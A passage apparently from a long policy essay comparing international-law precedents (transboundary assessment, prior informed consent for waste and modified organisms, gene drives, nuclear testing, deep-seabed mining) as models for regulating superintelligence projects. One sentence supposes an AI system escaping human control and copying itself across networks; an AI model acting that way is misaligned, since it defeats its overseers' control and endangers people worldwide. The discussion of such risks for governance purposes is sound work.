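In November 2025 the committee found that France had broken the convention by extending the life of the Tricastin-1 reactor without a cross-border assessment, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). The parties were due to consider confirming this finding in December 2026.

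None of these findings stopped a reactor, but they put a breach on record. That may matter to a government that cares about its reputation or expects to need its neighbours' cooperation, though Belarus evidently cared more about having the plant.

### Consent at the border

A right to refuse is stronger than a right to be consulted. Under a rule of prior informed consent, an activity may not go ahead until the affected state has the relevant information and agrees. The best-known example is the Basel Convention of 1989, which governments negotiated after scandals over waste dumped in poorer countries. In one, Italian traders left thousands of drums of toxic waste in the Nigerian port town of Koko.

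Under article 6 of the convention, a country that wants to export hazardous waste must notify the importing country in writing, or make the exporter do so. The importing country can agree, attach conditions, ask for more information or refuse. The exporting country may not let the waste leave until it has confirmation of the importing country's written consent and of a contract for handling the waste safely. Countries that the waste would pass through can refuse too, unless they have waived that right. If an exporter ships waste without consent, the exporting country must normally make sure the waste comes back.

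The Cartagena Protocol, a 2000 supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity, has a similar rule for living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds and fish. The rule applies before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the importing country's environment. That country normally has 270 days to decide, based on a risk assessment. Its silence does not count as consent, and it may refuse even if the science is uncertain.

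Both treaties work because a cargo has to cross a border, so the exporter can send a notice and the importing state can turn the cargo away. A refusal also restricts the exporting country very little. If Nigeria rejects a shipment of Italian waste, it controls only what enters its own territory, and Italy can still bury the waste at home or look for another buyer. A Dutch right to refuse the extension at Doel would have given the Netherlands control over what Belgium did within its own borders.

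The Cartagena Protocol is much weaker for organisms that cross borders without being shipped. Countries must take measures to prevent accidental crossings. Under article 17, a country must also notify the states at risk and consult them about how to respond, but only after it learns that an organism has been released and may spread abroad and do significant harm.

### A mosquito that needs no exporter

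Gene drives are the hardest case for these rules. An animal usually passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all offspring inherit it.

Suppose a mosquito with a gene drive mates with a wild one, and two of their offspring survive to breed. On average, only one of the two would inherit an ordinary gene, so the gene would stay rare, but both would inherit the drive. The number of carriers therefore doubles each generation, and one carrier becomes about a thousand after ten generations, which can take mosquitoes less than a year. The growth slows once carriers are common enough to mate mostly with one another, but by then the drive may have spread across a region.

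Gene drives are attractive because they spread on their own. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them African children, and a drive that reduced the number of malaria mosquitoes could reach villages that health workers cannot. But this spread also means that one country's decision would affect others. Mosquitoes from a release in Burkina Faso could fly into Ghana or Mali without anyone importing them. A lawyer might argue that releasing something designed to spread is an intentional movement across the border. Even so, there would be no shipment to hold back under the Cartagena procedure while Ghana decided whether to give its consent.

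In November 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to take a precautionary approach to gene drives (decision 14/19, *Synthetic biology*). Under the decision, governments should consider releases, even experimental ones, only after a case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to manage the risks. They should also ensure, "where appropriate", that the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities whom the release might affect has been sought or obtained.

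This consent belongs to communities, not to neighbouring states as it does under Basel, and the words "sought or obtained" suggest that asking might be enough. The decision also defers to national law and is not binding. Campaigners did not get the moratorium they wanted but still welcomed the result as a landmark, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees Precautionary Approach Synthetic Biology* (2018). Supporters of the technology were content too, and the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024) describes the decision as "cautious but supportive". Both sides can claim the decision, probably because it doesn't settle what happens if Burkina Faso says yes and Ghana says no.

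African governments have sought a regional approach. In 2018 an African Union expert panel recommended developing gene drives against malaria and harmonizing national rules, because mosquitoes cross borders. In West Africa, the bloc ECOWAS became one of the forums for that work. A shared review would let Ghanaian regulators examine a planned release in Burkina Faso, an opportunity the Cartagena Protocol does not give them. It would not necessarily let them stop the release, and countries can leave ECOWAS, as Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger did in January 2025.

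### Burkina Faso changes its mind

The project closest to an African release was Target Malaria, an international research consortium with a team in Burkina Faso. In July 2025 the country's biosafety and environmental agencies approved a release of genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, as a step toward later work. According to Target Malaria, an ethics committee and the affected villages also agreed. Kupferschmidt (2025) reported in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August.

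A week later the authorities sealed the project's facilities. The research ministry then halted all the project's activities in the country and said that staff would destroy the remaining samples, according to APAnews' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*. The halt also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda who were working on their own modified mosquitoes, according to Nakkazi's *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* (2025).

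Burkina Faso's military government could reverse its agencies' decision because the mosquitoes were on its own territory and could not sustain themselves for long. Workers sprayed the village with insecticide. A reversal would have achieved very little against a gene drive that had been spreading for a year. The country's refusal also does not protect it from a release in a neighboring country, since its ministry has no power to seal a laboratory in Ghana.

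Later work has mostly produced guidance. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, experts have written voluntary advice on assessing the risks of gene drives. The conservation union IUCN (2025) adopted a policy on synthetic biology that includes a section on free, prior and informed consent. Neither the advice nor the policy gives a neighbouring state a veto.

### Which kind of rule would fit AI?

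A superintelligence project in Nevada resembles the reactor and the gene drive more than the cargo of waste, because the danger would come from an activity inside one country and could reach Lagos without anyone exporting anything. Nigeria could use a consent rule to keep an American AI product off its market, as it can turn away a shipment of modified seed. That might protect Nigerians from a bad medical chatbot, but not from a system that escaped human control in Nevada and copied itself across computer networks.

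Espoo is the closer model, although its text fits AI badly. AI development is not on its list of projects, and adding an unlisted project requires the agreement of the country where it would take place. The convention also defines a transboundary impact as one "not exclusively of a global nature". The drafters presumably wanted to keep problems such as climate change out of a procedure for neighbours, but the phrase might also exclude a threat to everyone. Nigeria could answer that deaths in Lagos are a local effect, whatever happens elsewhere. In any case, the United States is not a party to the Espoo Convention, the Basel Convention, the Convention on Biological Diversity or the Cartagena Protocol, so none of them would bind it.

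A new treaty could correct these faults. If it followed the Doel ruling, Congress would need a published assessment of the danger to other countries before it voted, and foreigners could comment on the same terms as Americans. This would go well beyond Executive Order 12114, the Carter-era rule on effects abroad, but Congress could still approve the project over the objections of 192 other countries.

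Under these treaties, a state's right to refuse depends on whether the activity would take place in its own territory, rather than on how dangerous it is. Old car batteries need the importing country's consent, but a nuclear power station doesn't need the consent of other countries, although it could do far more harm. Governments have considered and rejected a veto over reactors abroad, but the treaties don't show that they have done so for every dangerous activity. States have good reasons to insist on deciding what happens in their own territory when an accident would devastate a region and leave the rest of the world able to help. They have never had to decide whether the same rule should apply to an activity that might leave no survivors.

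Under the Basel Convention, a country can refuse a shipment of hazardous waste, and the shipment can go to another country instead. A superintelligence would put every country at risk, so if each country's consent were required, a single refusal would have to stop the project.

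## What does the history of nuclear testing show?

Nuclear weapons testing is the closest precedent for one country taking risks with everybody's lives. Between 1945 and 1980, five governments set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere without first asking the rest of the world, and the radioactive fallout reached every part of it.

### The chance of igniting the air

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in an experiment code-named Trinity. While the bomb was being planned, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction could have spread through the atmosphere and perhaps to the hydrogen in the oceans. Another physicist, Arthur Compton, called this "the ultimate catastrophe". According to Science Musings (1992), he wrote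 that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking that chance.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project's scientists, asked Hans Bethe and others to check whether a nuclear explosion could set the air on fire. Such a fire could spread only if fusion produced heat faster than the hot gas lost it, and they calculated that it would not. In Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that detailed work by Emil Konopinski had settled the question. Enrico Fermi still offered his colleagues a bet before the test on whether the air would ignite, to relieve the tension.

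Accounts differ on whether the scientists thought any risk of igniting the atmosphere remained. According to a 1959 magazine article quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure was "slightly less". Bethe thought ignition was impossible, and his account fits the physics better. But if Compton had such a limit, he was willing to accept almost 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people, about 94% of whom lived outside the United States.

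No legislature voted on the test. Congress had paid for the project, but only a few of its leaders knew what the money was for. In a 1946 paper, after the test, Teller, Konopinski and a colleague wrote up the calculations on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they still recommended further work. The scientists were right that the test would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody outside the project could have corrected them if they had been wrong.

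Trinity did harm people nearby. The Army didn't warn the ranch families around the site about fallout, and one rancher recalled in *5:30 A.M. July 16, 1945* that they "had no idea what radioactivity was". When Congress set up compensation for people downwind of nuclear tests in 1990, it left out the New Mexico families. It added them in July 2025, 80 years after the explosion.

### Castle Bravo

By 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, was running American nuclear tests with the president's approval. Congress had given it that power in a 1946 Act and paid for its work, but did not vote on individual explosions. Many of the largest tests took place in the Marshall Islands, a group of Pacific atolls that the United States governed as a United Nations trust territory.

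On 1 March 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission and the military exploded a hydrogen bomb on a reef at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. Planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation is that one form of lithium in the fuel fed the reaction, though the designers had expected it to contribute very little.

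The historian Alex Wellerstein describes 6 megatons as the maximum prediction, but Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, that the designers had calculated an upper limit of 15 megatons and sent it to the test's scientific leaders on 18 February. The designers did not expect a yield that high but thought safety planning should allow for it. The leader of the scientific group used an even higher figure to decide how far away to keep the task force's aircraft.

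The islanders had a smaller margin of safety. Before a large test in 1952, the task force moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. For the 1954 series, it planned to evacuate people only if fallout reached them. The task force thought evacuating them beforehand was unnecessary, and the Navy's Pacific command thought it was politically undesirable.

At a briefing the night before the Castle Bravo nuclear test, commanders looked at a forecast in which some winds blew toward Rongelap, an inhabited atoll more than 100 miles away. They decided the fallout would not reach it. Within hours, fallout fell on Rongelap like snow and children played in it, according to *Its the 70th anniversary of the Castle Bravo nuclear test* (2024). The military first evacuated its own 28 men from another atoll, and evacuated the people of Rongelap two days after the explosion. It evacuated 236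 islanders in all. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number who received too much radiation at about 665.

The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, blamed an unexpected change in the wind. The task force's own weather officers objected, and Kunkle and Ristvet also reject his explanation. The winds were close to the forecast, and the islands would have been contaminated even at the expected yield. The explosion had pulverized a coral reef, producing large radioactive particles that fell quickly.

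The fallout also hit the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23. The boat was between 14 and 25 miles outside the official danger area, depending on the source. The government had drawn that area to keep foreigners from learning about the bombs, so staying outside it did not make anyone safe. A later estimate put the crew's radiation dose at 290 roentgens, compared with the AEC's limit of 3.9 for its own staff.

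The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. American doctors attributed his death to his medical treatment, which included dozens of transfusions. Even if they were right, he needed treatment only because of the fallout.

Secrecy made the harm worse. The public learned of the accident when the boat reached port, and American specialists would not tell Japanese doctors what was in the ash. The AEC shared a bleak report on the crew's health with its congressional oversight committee but asked the members to keep it secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the AEC took almost a year to confirm the size of the explosion.

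The United States gave Kuboyama's widow about $2,800 and, in January 1955, paid Japan $2 million. Islanders exposed to the fallout got nothing until the mid-1960s. A tribunal set up in the 1980s eventually awarded the Marshallese more than $2 billion, but the United States had provided a fund of only $150 million, so most of the awards remain unpaid.

### The islanders' petition

Seven weeks after Bravo, leaders of the Marshallese Congress sent the United Nations a complaint signed by the committee's members and 100 other islanders. Collecting more signatures would have meant a three-month voyage around the islands, according to the text in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954). The petition praises the American administration but asks it to stop the tests immediately. If the tests were "absolutely necessary" for the good of all the world's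 people, the islanders wanted evacuation beforehand, safety instruction, medical training and fair payment for lost land.

The islanders had an unusually strong claim to a say in the testing, but they could not vote in American elections. They qualified under the all-affected principle because Bravo had put their lives at risk. They also qualified under the narrower all-subjected principle, because the United States governed them and had moved whole communities off their atolls.

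The petition went to the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised trust territories. India proposed that the Council ask the International Court of Justice whether the tests were legal, and that the tests stop until the Court answered. Only India and Syria voted for this, with seven members against, according to Gerig, in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*. The Council instead adopted a British, French and Belgian resolution by nine votes to three, and the United States voted both times even though the tests were its own. The resolution accepted that the United States might consider more tests necessary, and recommended the precautions the islanders had asked for (Hansard (1954)).

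In private, American officials were less confident about the law. In the State Department's *India’s Proposed Move to Have the General Assembly Seek an Advisory Opinion*, they maintained that the tests were legal but advised keeping the question away from the court. They could not be sure of winning, and did not want to be seen defying even an advisory opinion.

The Marshall Islanders repeated their petition in March 1956, before the next tests in the islands. By 1958 the United States had exploded 67 nuclear devices there.

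### Margolis against McDougal and Schlei

In 1955 the *Yale Law Journal* published two opposing articles on the tests. Emanuel Margolis argued that the tests were unlawful. Myres McDougal, a Yale professor, and Norbert Schlei argued that they were reasonable security measures. McDougal summarized both positions in an editorial the same year.

Margolis argued mainly that the high seas are open to everyone. In his view, a state could restrict ships there only under powers that custom gives all states or under a treaty that binds the states concerned, and neither allowed the United States to put a 400,000-square-mile warning area around its tests. He also argued that the tests polluted international waters and air and violated the UN Charter and the trusteeship agreement.

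McDougal (1955), in *The Hydrogen Bomb Tests and the International Law of the Sea*, replied that freedom of the seas had never been absolute, since states had long restricted shipping for customs enforcement, fisheries and naval exercises. He described the law of the sea as a continuing process in which states make claims and other states accept or reject them, and the test for every claim is whether it is reasonable. He wrote that the warning areas were temporary and hardly affected shipping, while the tests helped the United States and its allies prepare to defend themselves when no effective arms control existed.

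McDougal was probably right that the law required some balancing. But in his editorial he weighs only the inconvenience to ships and fishing, and does not mention the people of Rongelap or the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew. Under his theory, a claim becomes law only when other states tolerate it, and Japan and India were objecting loudly. If their objections counted for little because the American government thought the tests essential, the United States was judging its own claim.

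### Protests from people without a vote

Japan's parliament, the Diet, could not vote on American tests either. In April 1954 both houses called for international control of atomic energy, and in February 1956 they asked for an end to hydrogen bomb tests. The United States began a new series in the Pacific that May. Britain and the Soviet Union were also testing, so Japanese voters faced fallout from the tests of three governments they had not elected.

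Albert Schweitzer, a doctor and theologian who had won the Nobel Peace Prize, made the best-known individual appeal. In April 1957 Norwegian radio broadcast his "Declaration of Conscience", which warned that fallout endangered later generations and urged the public to demand an end to tests. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, replied in an open letter that there was some risk, but that it was very small compared with others people accept in everyday life.

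Libby was right that the average dose was low. But the tests did not meet Hansson's requirement of a fair exchange of risks, because a farmer in India got no comparable benefit from an American bomb.

Libby had also helped decide who would get the fallout. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, he thought exploding bombs on reefs might make more of the radioactive material fall nearby and less spread around the world. Other advisers doubted this, but he later had sand loaded onto test barges for the same purpose. The sand made no noticeable difference. If it had worked, it would have reduced the fallout for billions of people by increasing it for the islanders, and neither group had a say.

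### How many people did fallout kill?

At its peak in 1963, fallout added about 5% to the radiation that the average person received from natural sources. The added risk to each person was very small, but it applied to more than 3 billion people.

One way to estimate the deaths is to add up everyone's radiation dose and multiply by the risk of fatal cancer per unit of dose. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimated in 1993 that atmospheric tests would give humanity a total dose of about 30 million person-sieverts. Most of that dose comes from radioactive carbon, which lasts for thousands of years. At one fatal cancer for every 20 person-sieverts, a common figure in radiation protection, the tests would eventually kill about 1.5 million people. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaign group, estimated in 1991 that the tests would cause 430,000 cancer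 deaths by 2000 and 2.4 million in the long run.

These calculations assume that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. If very low doses do proportionally less harm, or none, the true number could be far lower. The same UN committee has since advised against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to count deaths. No one can check the total directly either, because cancers from fallout look like other cancers and are a tiny fraction of all cases.

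This uncertainty also prevents victims and their families from getting redress. If a Soviet test gave a woman in Peru fatal leukaemia, her family has no way of knowing, and no court could tell them which government to sue.

### The 1963 treaty

Bravo prompted calls for a halt to testing. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" in 1954. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within weeks. According to the National Security Archive, they argued that the United States was ahead and that the Soviet Union could use a pause to catch up and then break the agreement.

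The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remain legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

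The US Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. The Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, which was 66. A president could order a test that spread fallout around the world without a Senate vote, but needed those 66 senators to make a binding promise to stop. To win over doubters, President Kennedy promised to run an active programme of underground tests and stay ready to resume atmospheric ones.

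The treaty protected outsiders very well, since fallout dropped sharply within a few years, but it did much less to end the arms race. The nuclear powers carried out most of their roughly 2,000 tests after 1963, nearly all underground. In 1974, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, a hundredth of Bravo's yield.

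### Australia and New Zealand go to court

France refused to sign the 1963 treaty. From 1966 its government tested bombs in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, and small amounts of fallout reached Australia and New Zealand. In May 1973 both countries sued France at the International Court of Justice. In 1954 both had voted against asking the same court about the American tests.

Australia argued that each country has a right to decide whether its people will be exposed to radiation from artificial sources, and that France had violated this right by depositing fallout on Australian territory without Australia's consent. This argument did not depend on proving that anyone had fallen ill. If the court had accepted it, the ruling would have been the closest thing in international law to a requirement of consent for risks imposed from abroad.

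On 22 June 1973 the court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the two countries while it considered the cases. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and continued testing. But in 1974 French leaders announced that they would move their tests underground after that year's series.

The court decided in December 1974, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France. It concluded that Australia and New Zealand had therefore got what they wanted and that there was nothing left to decide. Four of the dissenting judges pointed out in a joint opinion that Australia had also asked for a ruling that the tests were unlawful, which the court never gave.

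The judgment allowed the two countries to return to court if its basis changed. In 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a new series of underground tests, and New Zealand asked the court to reopen its case, arguing among other things that France had to assess the environmental risks first. The court refused by twelve votes to three, because the 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. France carried out six tests in the new series and stopped for good in January 1996.

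The lawsuits may have encouraged France to move its nuclear tests underground, although protests and boycotts were also pressing it to do so. People in French Polynesia, who had faced the most fallout, had no French compensation law until 2010.

### Testing since October 2025

The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992. Congress passed a law that year banning American tests after September 1996, unless another country tested after that date. India tested in 1998, which lifted the ban without another vote in Congress. A ban on superintelligence with a similar clause could end because of a decision in Beijing, whatever American voters then thought of the danger. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, has never entered into force.

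On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons. It was also unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. The energy secretary said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin told officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. Experts who spoke to Losey (2025, *Experts*) expected that if the United States resumed full testing, other countries would follow and would learn more from testing than the Americans would.

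The dispute since then has largely been about secret tests. A country can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which is called decoupling. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports allegations that China is doing this. On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, detonated conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

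### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like these tests, a dangerous AI project would expose people abroad to a risk they had not accepted, and its developers would have military and commercial reasons to keep the details secret. Rivalry would also make stopping harder. In 1954 the Joint Chiefs opposed a moratorium with almost the same argument that American opponents of an AI pause now make about China.

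The calculations before Trinity and Bravo also show the risk of relying on a project's own experts. The experts were right that Trinity would not ignite the atmosphere, but they badly underestimated Bravo's yield. In both cases they understood the relevant physics fairly well, but nobody has an equally good theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

A nuclear test happens at a particular time and place, so governments could count tests and agree on what to ban. AI development is more continuous, since a company can train a system, modify it and run thousands of copies. A legislature would have to choose which of these steps needs permission.

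Atmospheric tests were also hard to hide. Other countries could detect the fallout and shock waves, which made the 1963 treaty possible without inspectors. A large data centre is visible from space and uses a lot of electricity, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is training a superintelligence or serving customers. In that respect AI is more like muffled underground tests, where governments still argue about who is cheating.

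Finally, governments carried out nuclear tests themselves, whereas private companies are building the most advanced AI. Kennedy could stop American tests with an order, and Australia could take France to court. A president would generally need a law to stop the AI companies, and another country could sue only the government that had let them proceed. But private development could also make control easier, because a government may be more willing to restrict a company than its own weapons programme. That advantage would shrink if the government came to see the company's work as essential to national security.

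The protests that followed Bravo took nine years to produce a treaty, and the nuclear powers set off hundreds more bombs in the meantime. People could keep protesting for that long because each explosion, though harmful, left almost everyone alive.

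## Can a national statute license activity in areas that belong to no country?

In the 1950s, critics of American nuclear tests argued that the freedom of the high seas barred the United States from closing off part of the Pacific. The US government now relies on the same freedom to let companies mine the Pacific seabed. Seabed mining endangers far fewer people than fallout did, but it is a good test of what a legislature's vote can achieve, because Congress passed a statute specifically to license it.

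The companies want nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper and grow a few millimetres every million years. The companies are mostly interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a vast stretch of seabed between Hawaii and Mexico that lies outside every country's jurisdiction.

### The common heritage of mankind

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which has about 170 parties, calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area" and declares it "the common heritage of mankind". Under the convention's *Principles Governing the Area*, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and no state, company or person may appropriate it. All rights in its minerals belong to mankind as a whole. States must not recognize any claim to minerals taken outside the convention's system.

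The International Seabed Authority acts on mankind's behalf. A company that wants a contract needs a member country to sponsor it. A commission of experts reviews the company's plan, and if it recommends approval, the plan goes ahead unless two-thirds of the votes in the Authority's 36-member Council are against it. The Authority must also protect the marine environment and share the financial benefits of mining fairly, with particular attention to developing countries.

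The Authority has so far issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but no permits for commercial mining, because its members have not agreed on the rules. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru used a treaty clause that gave the Authority two years to finish the rules, but it missed the deadline. More than 40 governments now oppose mining in the Area until scientists know more about the risks. The Council put off the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. A company that has spent years preparing to mine can reasonably complain about the delay, although many of those governments want it.

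### What Congress claimed, and what it disclaimed

The UN General Assembly declared the deep seabed a common heritage in 1970, before the convention existed, and the United States voted in favour. Governments were still negotiating the convention when the U.S. Congress passed its own mining law, the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980). Congress wanted a supply of metals that foreign governments could not cut off, and it feared that nobody would invest in the technology while the law was uncertain. It recorded the American legal opinion that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, subject to a duty of reasonable regard for other states' interests.

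The Act forbids Americans to explore or mine the deep seabed without authorization. They can get a licence to explore and then a permit to mine from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for the oceans and weather. A company incorporated in the United States counts as American even if foreigners own it. A permit holder owns whatever it brings up and can sell it.

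In the Act, Congress asserted jurisdiction only over American citizens and ships, and over foreigners already subject to American law. It explicitly disclaimed sovereignty over the seabed and ownership of any part of it.

This limits the protection a permit gives. If NOAA gives an American company a permit for a patch of seabed, and a Chinese company arrives at the same patch with a contract from the Authority, the American company has no right under the Act to keep it out. The Act provides only that the Secretary of State will try to settle the dispute peacefully, for example through negotiation or arbitration.

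The permit excludes other Americans and the nationals of "reciprocating states", which are countries that regulate their own miners in a compatible way and keep them out of areas NOAA has licensed. In return, NOAA may not license areas those countries have already licensed. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan passed similar laws in the early 1980s and agreed with the United States to avoid overlapping claims. All four later joined the convention, so they now have a duty not to recognize mining rights acquired outside it.

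Congress wanted governments to agree on reserves where nobody would mine, but it specified that the Act did not let the United States create one unilaterally, and that the United States should not recognize one that another state had claimed unilaterally. In Congress's view, a country could let its own miners work the seabed, but it could not bar other countries' miners from part of it. That is consistent if mining is a freedom, because a reserve would restrict foreigners and a permit supposedly does not. But a permit does reduce what foreigners can mine, because the permit holder takes nodules that they could have mined.

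### An interim law, 46 years later

Congress described the Act as transitional. It would regulate American miners until a seabed treaty took effect for the United States, and one of its stated purposes was to encourage such a treaty. Congress also planned a fund to share revenue with the international community, but the tax that would have paid for it expired in 1990, before anyone had mined the seabed commercially.

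The interim period ends only when the United States chooses to join a treaty. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982 because of its mining provisions. The United States signed a 1994 agreement that removed many of the features he had objected to, but the Senate has never voted on ratification. A statute that licensed superintelligence projects "pending an international agreement" would have the same weakness, because the country issuing the licences could prolong the interim period indefinitely by staying out of the agreement.

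On 24 April 2025 President Trump gave the Act new importance by issuing Executive Order 14285, *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (White House, 2025). The order cites a "core national security and economic interest" in seabed minerals and directs agencies to speed up permits. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America’s Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (White House, 2025), confirms that the order covers minerals beyond national jurisdiction. Congress did not vote again, because the president was using permission it had given 45 years earlier as a temporary measure while it waited for a treaty that now exists.

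### The Metals Company applies to Washington

Five days after the order, The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to NOAA through its American subsidiary. Two of its other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining, already held exploration contracts from the Authority for much of the same area. The company was therefore asking the US government for permission to mine nodules it had explored for under the Authority's rules.

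The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said in 2025 that the ban on mining outside the convention binds every state, including those that never joined. China's foreign ministry said the American order violated international law. In *The seabed is not a no-man's land*, a commentary for the *Jamaica Gleaner*, Petrovich (2026) accuses the United States of trying to appropriate resources that belong to all humanity.

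In July 2025 the Authority's Council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their contracts. NORI called this unlawful and in June 2026 took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes it as the chamber's first contested case. NORI asked the judges to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July they let it continue but unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions to the company, according to the tribunal's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). They have not yet ruled on the merits. Also in July, the Council extended a disputed exploration contract, apparently NORI's, due to expire on the 22nd.

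The application has moved faster in Washington, where NOAA certified the exploration part, an early step toward a licence. On 30 September two conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency had not let the public see the studies of environmental effects or the evidence that the company qualified (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other companies have followed, and by October the areas claimed under the American process were comparable in size to those licensed by the Authority (The Maritime Executive, *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, 2026).

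Neither lawsuit is likely to settle whether Congress can license mining in the Area. The Hamburg case is about how the Authority treats its own contractors, and the American case is about whether NOAA followed the procedure Congress set. If the conservation groups win, NOAA will probably have to publish the documents and try again. An American court can find a licence invalid under the Act, but it is very unlikely to find that Congress needed other countries' agreement to pass it.

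The government is also selling mining leases in American waters, where US jurisdiction is undisputed. In November it auctioned leases near American Samoa, days after a court had ruled against the process (Euronews, *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling*, 2026). A judge then found that a planned sale near Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands violated the Endangered Species Act (Mulkey, *How the courts could still sink Trump's deep-sea mining plans*, 2026). None of these territories has a voting member of Congress, so even undisputed jurisdiction does not guarantee residents a vote in the legislature.

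### Does the common-heritage rule bind the United States?

The American case rests first on the rule that a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it. Its proponents argue that without the convention, nodules are like fish on the high seas, which belong to nobody until somebody catches them. The 1970 resolution does not change this, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and the United States voted for it expecting a treaty to define "common heritage". Even if the principle has since become customary law, the United States can claim to be a persistent objector, a state that escapes a customary rule by opposing it while it was forming.

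Those who disagree say the principle is customary law and binds every country. The General Assembly adopted the 1970 resolution by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, and most countries have since joined the convention. The convention's ban on appropriation applies to every "State", whereas its liability provision, two articles later, applies only to "States Parties", so the drafters apparently thought of the ban as universal. The United States is also an odd persistent objector, because Congress endorsed the common-heritage principle in the same Act that authorizes the mining.

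These arguments may well show that customary law bars anyone from claiming the deep seabed, and the United States has disclaimed any wish to do so. They are much weaker evidence that custom requires a country outside the convention to send its companies to the Authority for permission. But the comparison with fish is also weak, because a fish stock can recover within years if fishermen leave enough behind, whereas a nodule field would take millions of years to grow back. Whoever mines a field first therefore takes it from everyone who might have come later.

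In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) argues that the customary duties to prevent pollution and assess a project's effects bind the United States whoever owns the nodules, because mining machines stir up sediment that drifts across the boundaries of the licensed area. He suggests that the Authority's Council could ask for an advisory opinion, which would not need American consent. But these duties, which the International Court of Justice applied to the Uruguayan pulp mill and the Costa Rican road, require a state to be careful and do not give anyone else a veto.

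### A permit that other countries can ignore

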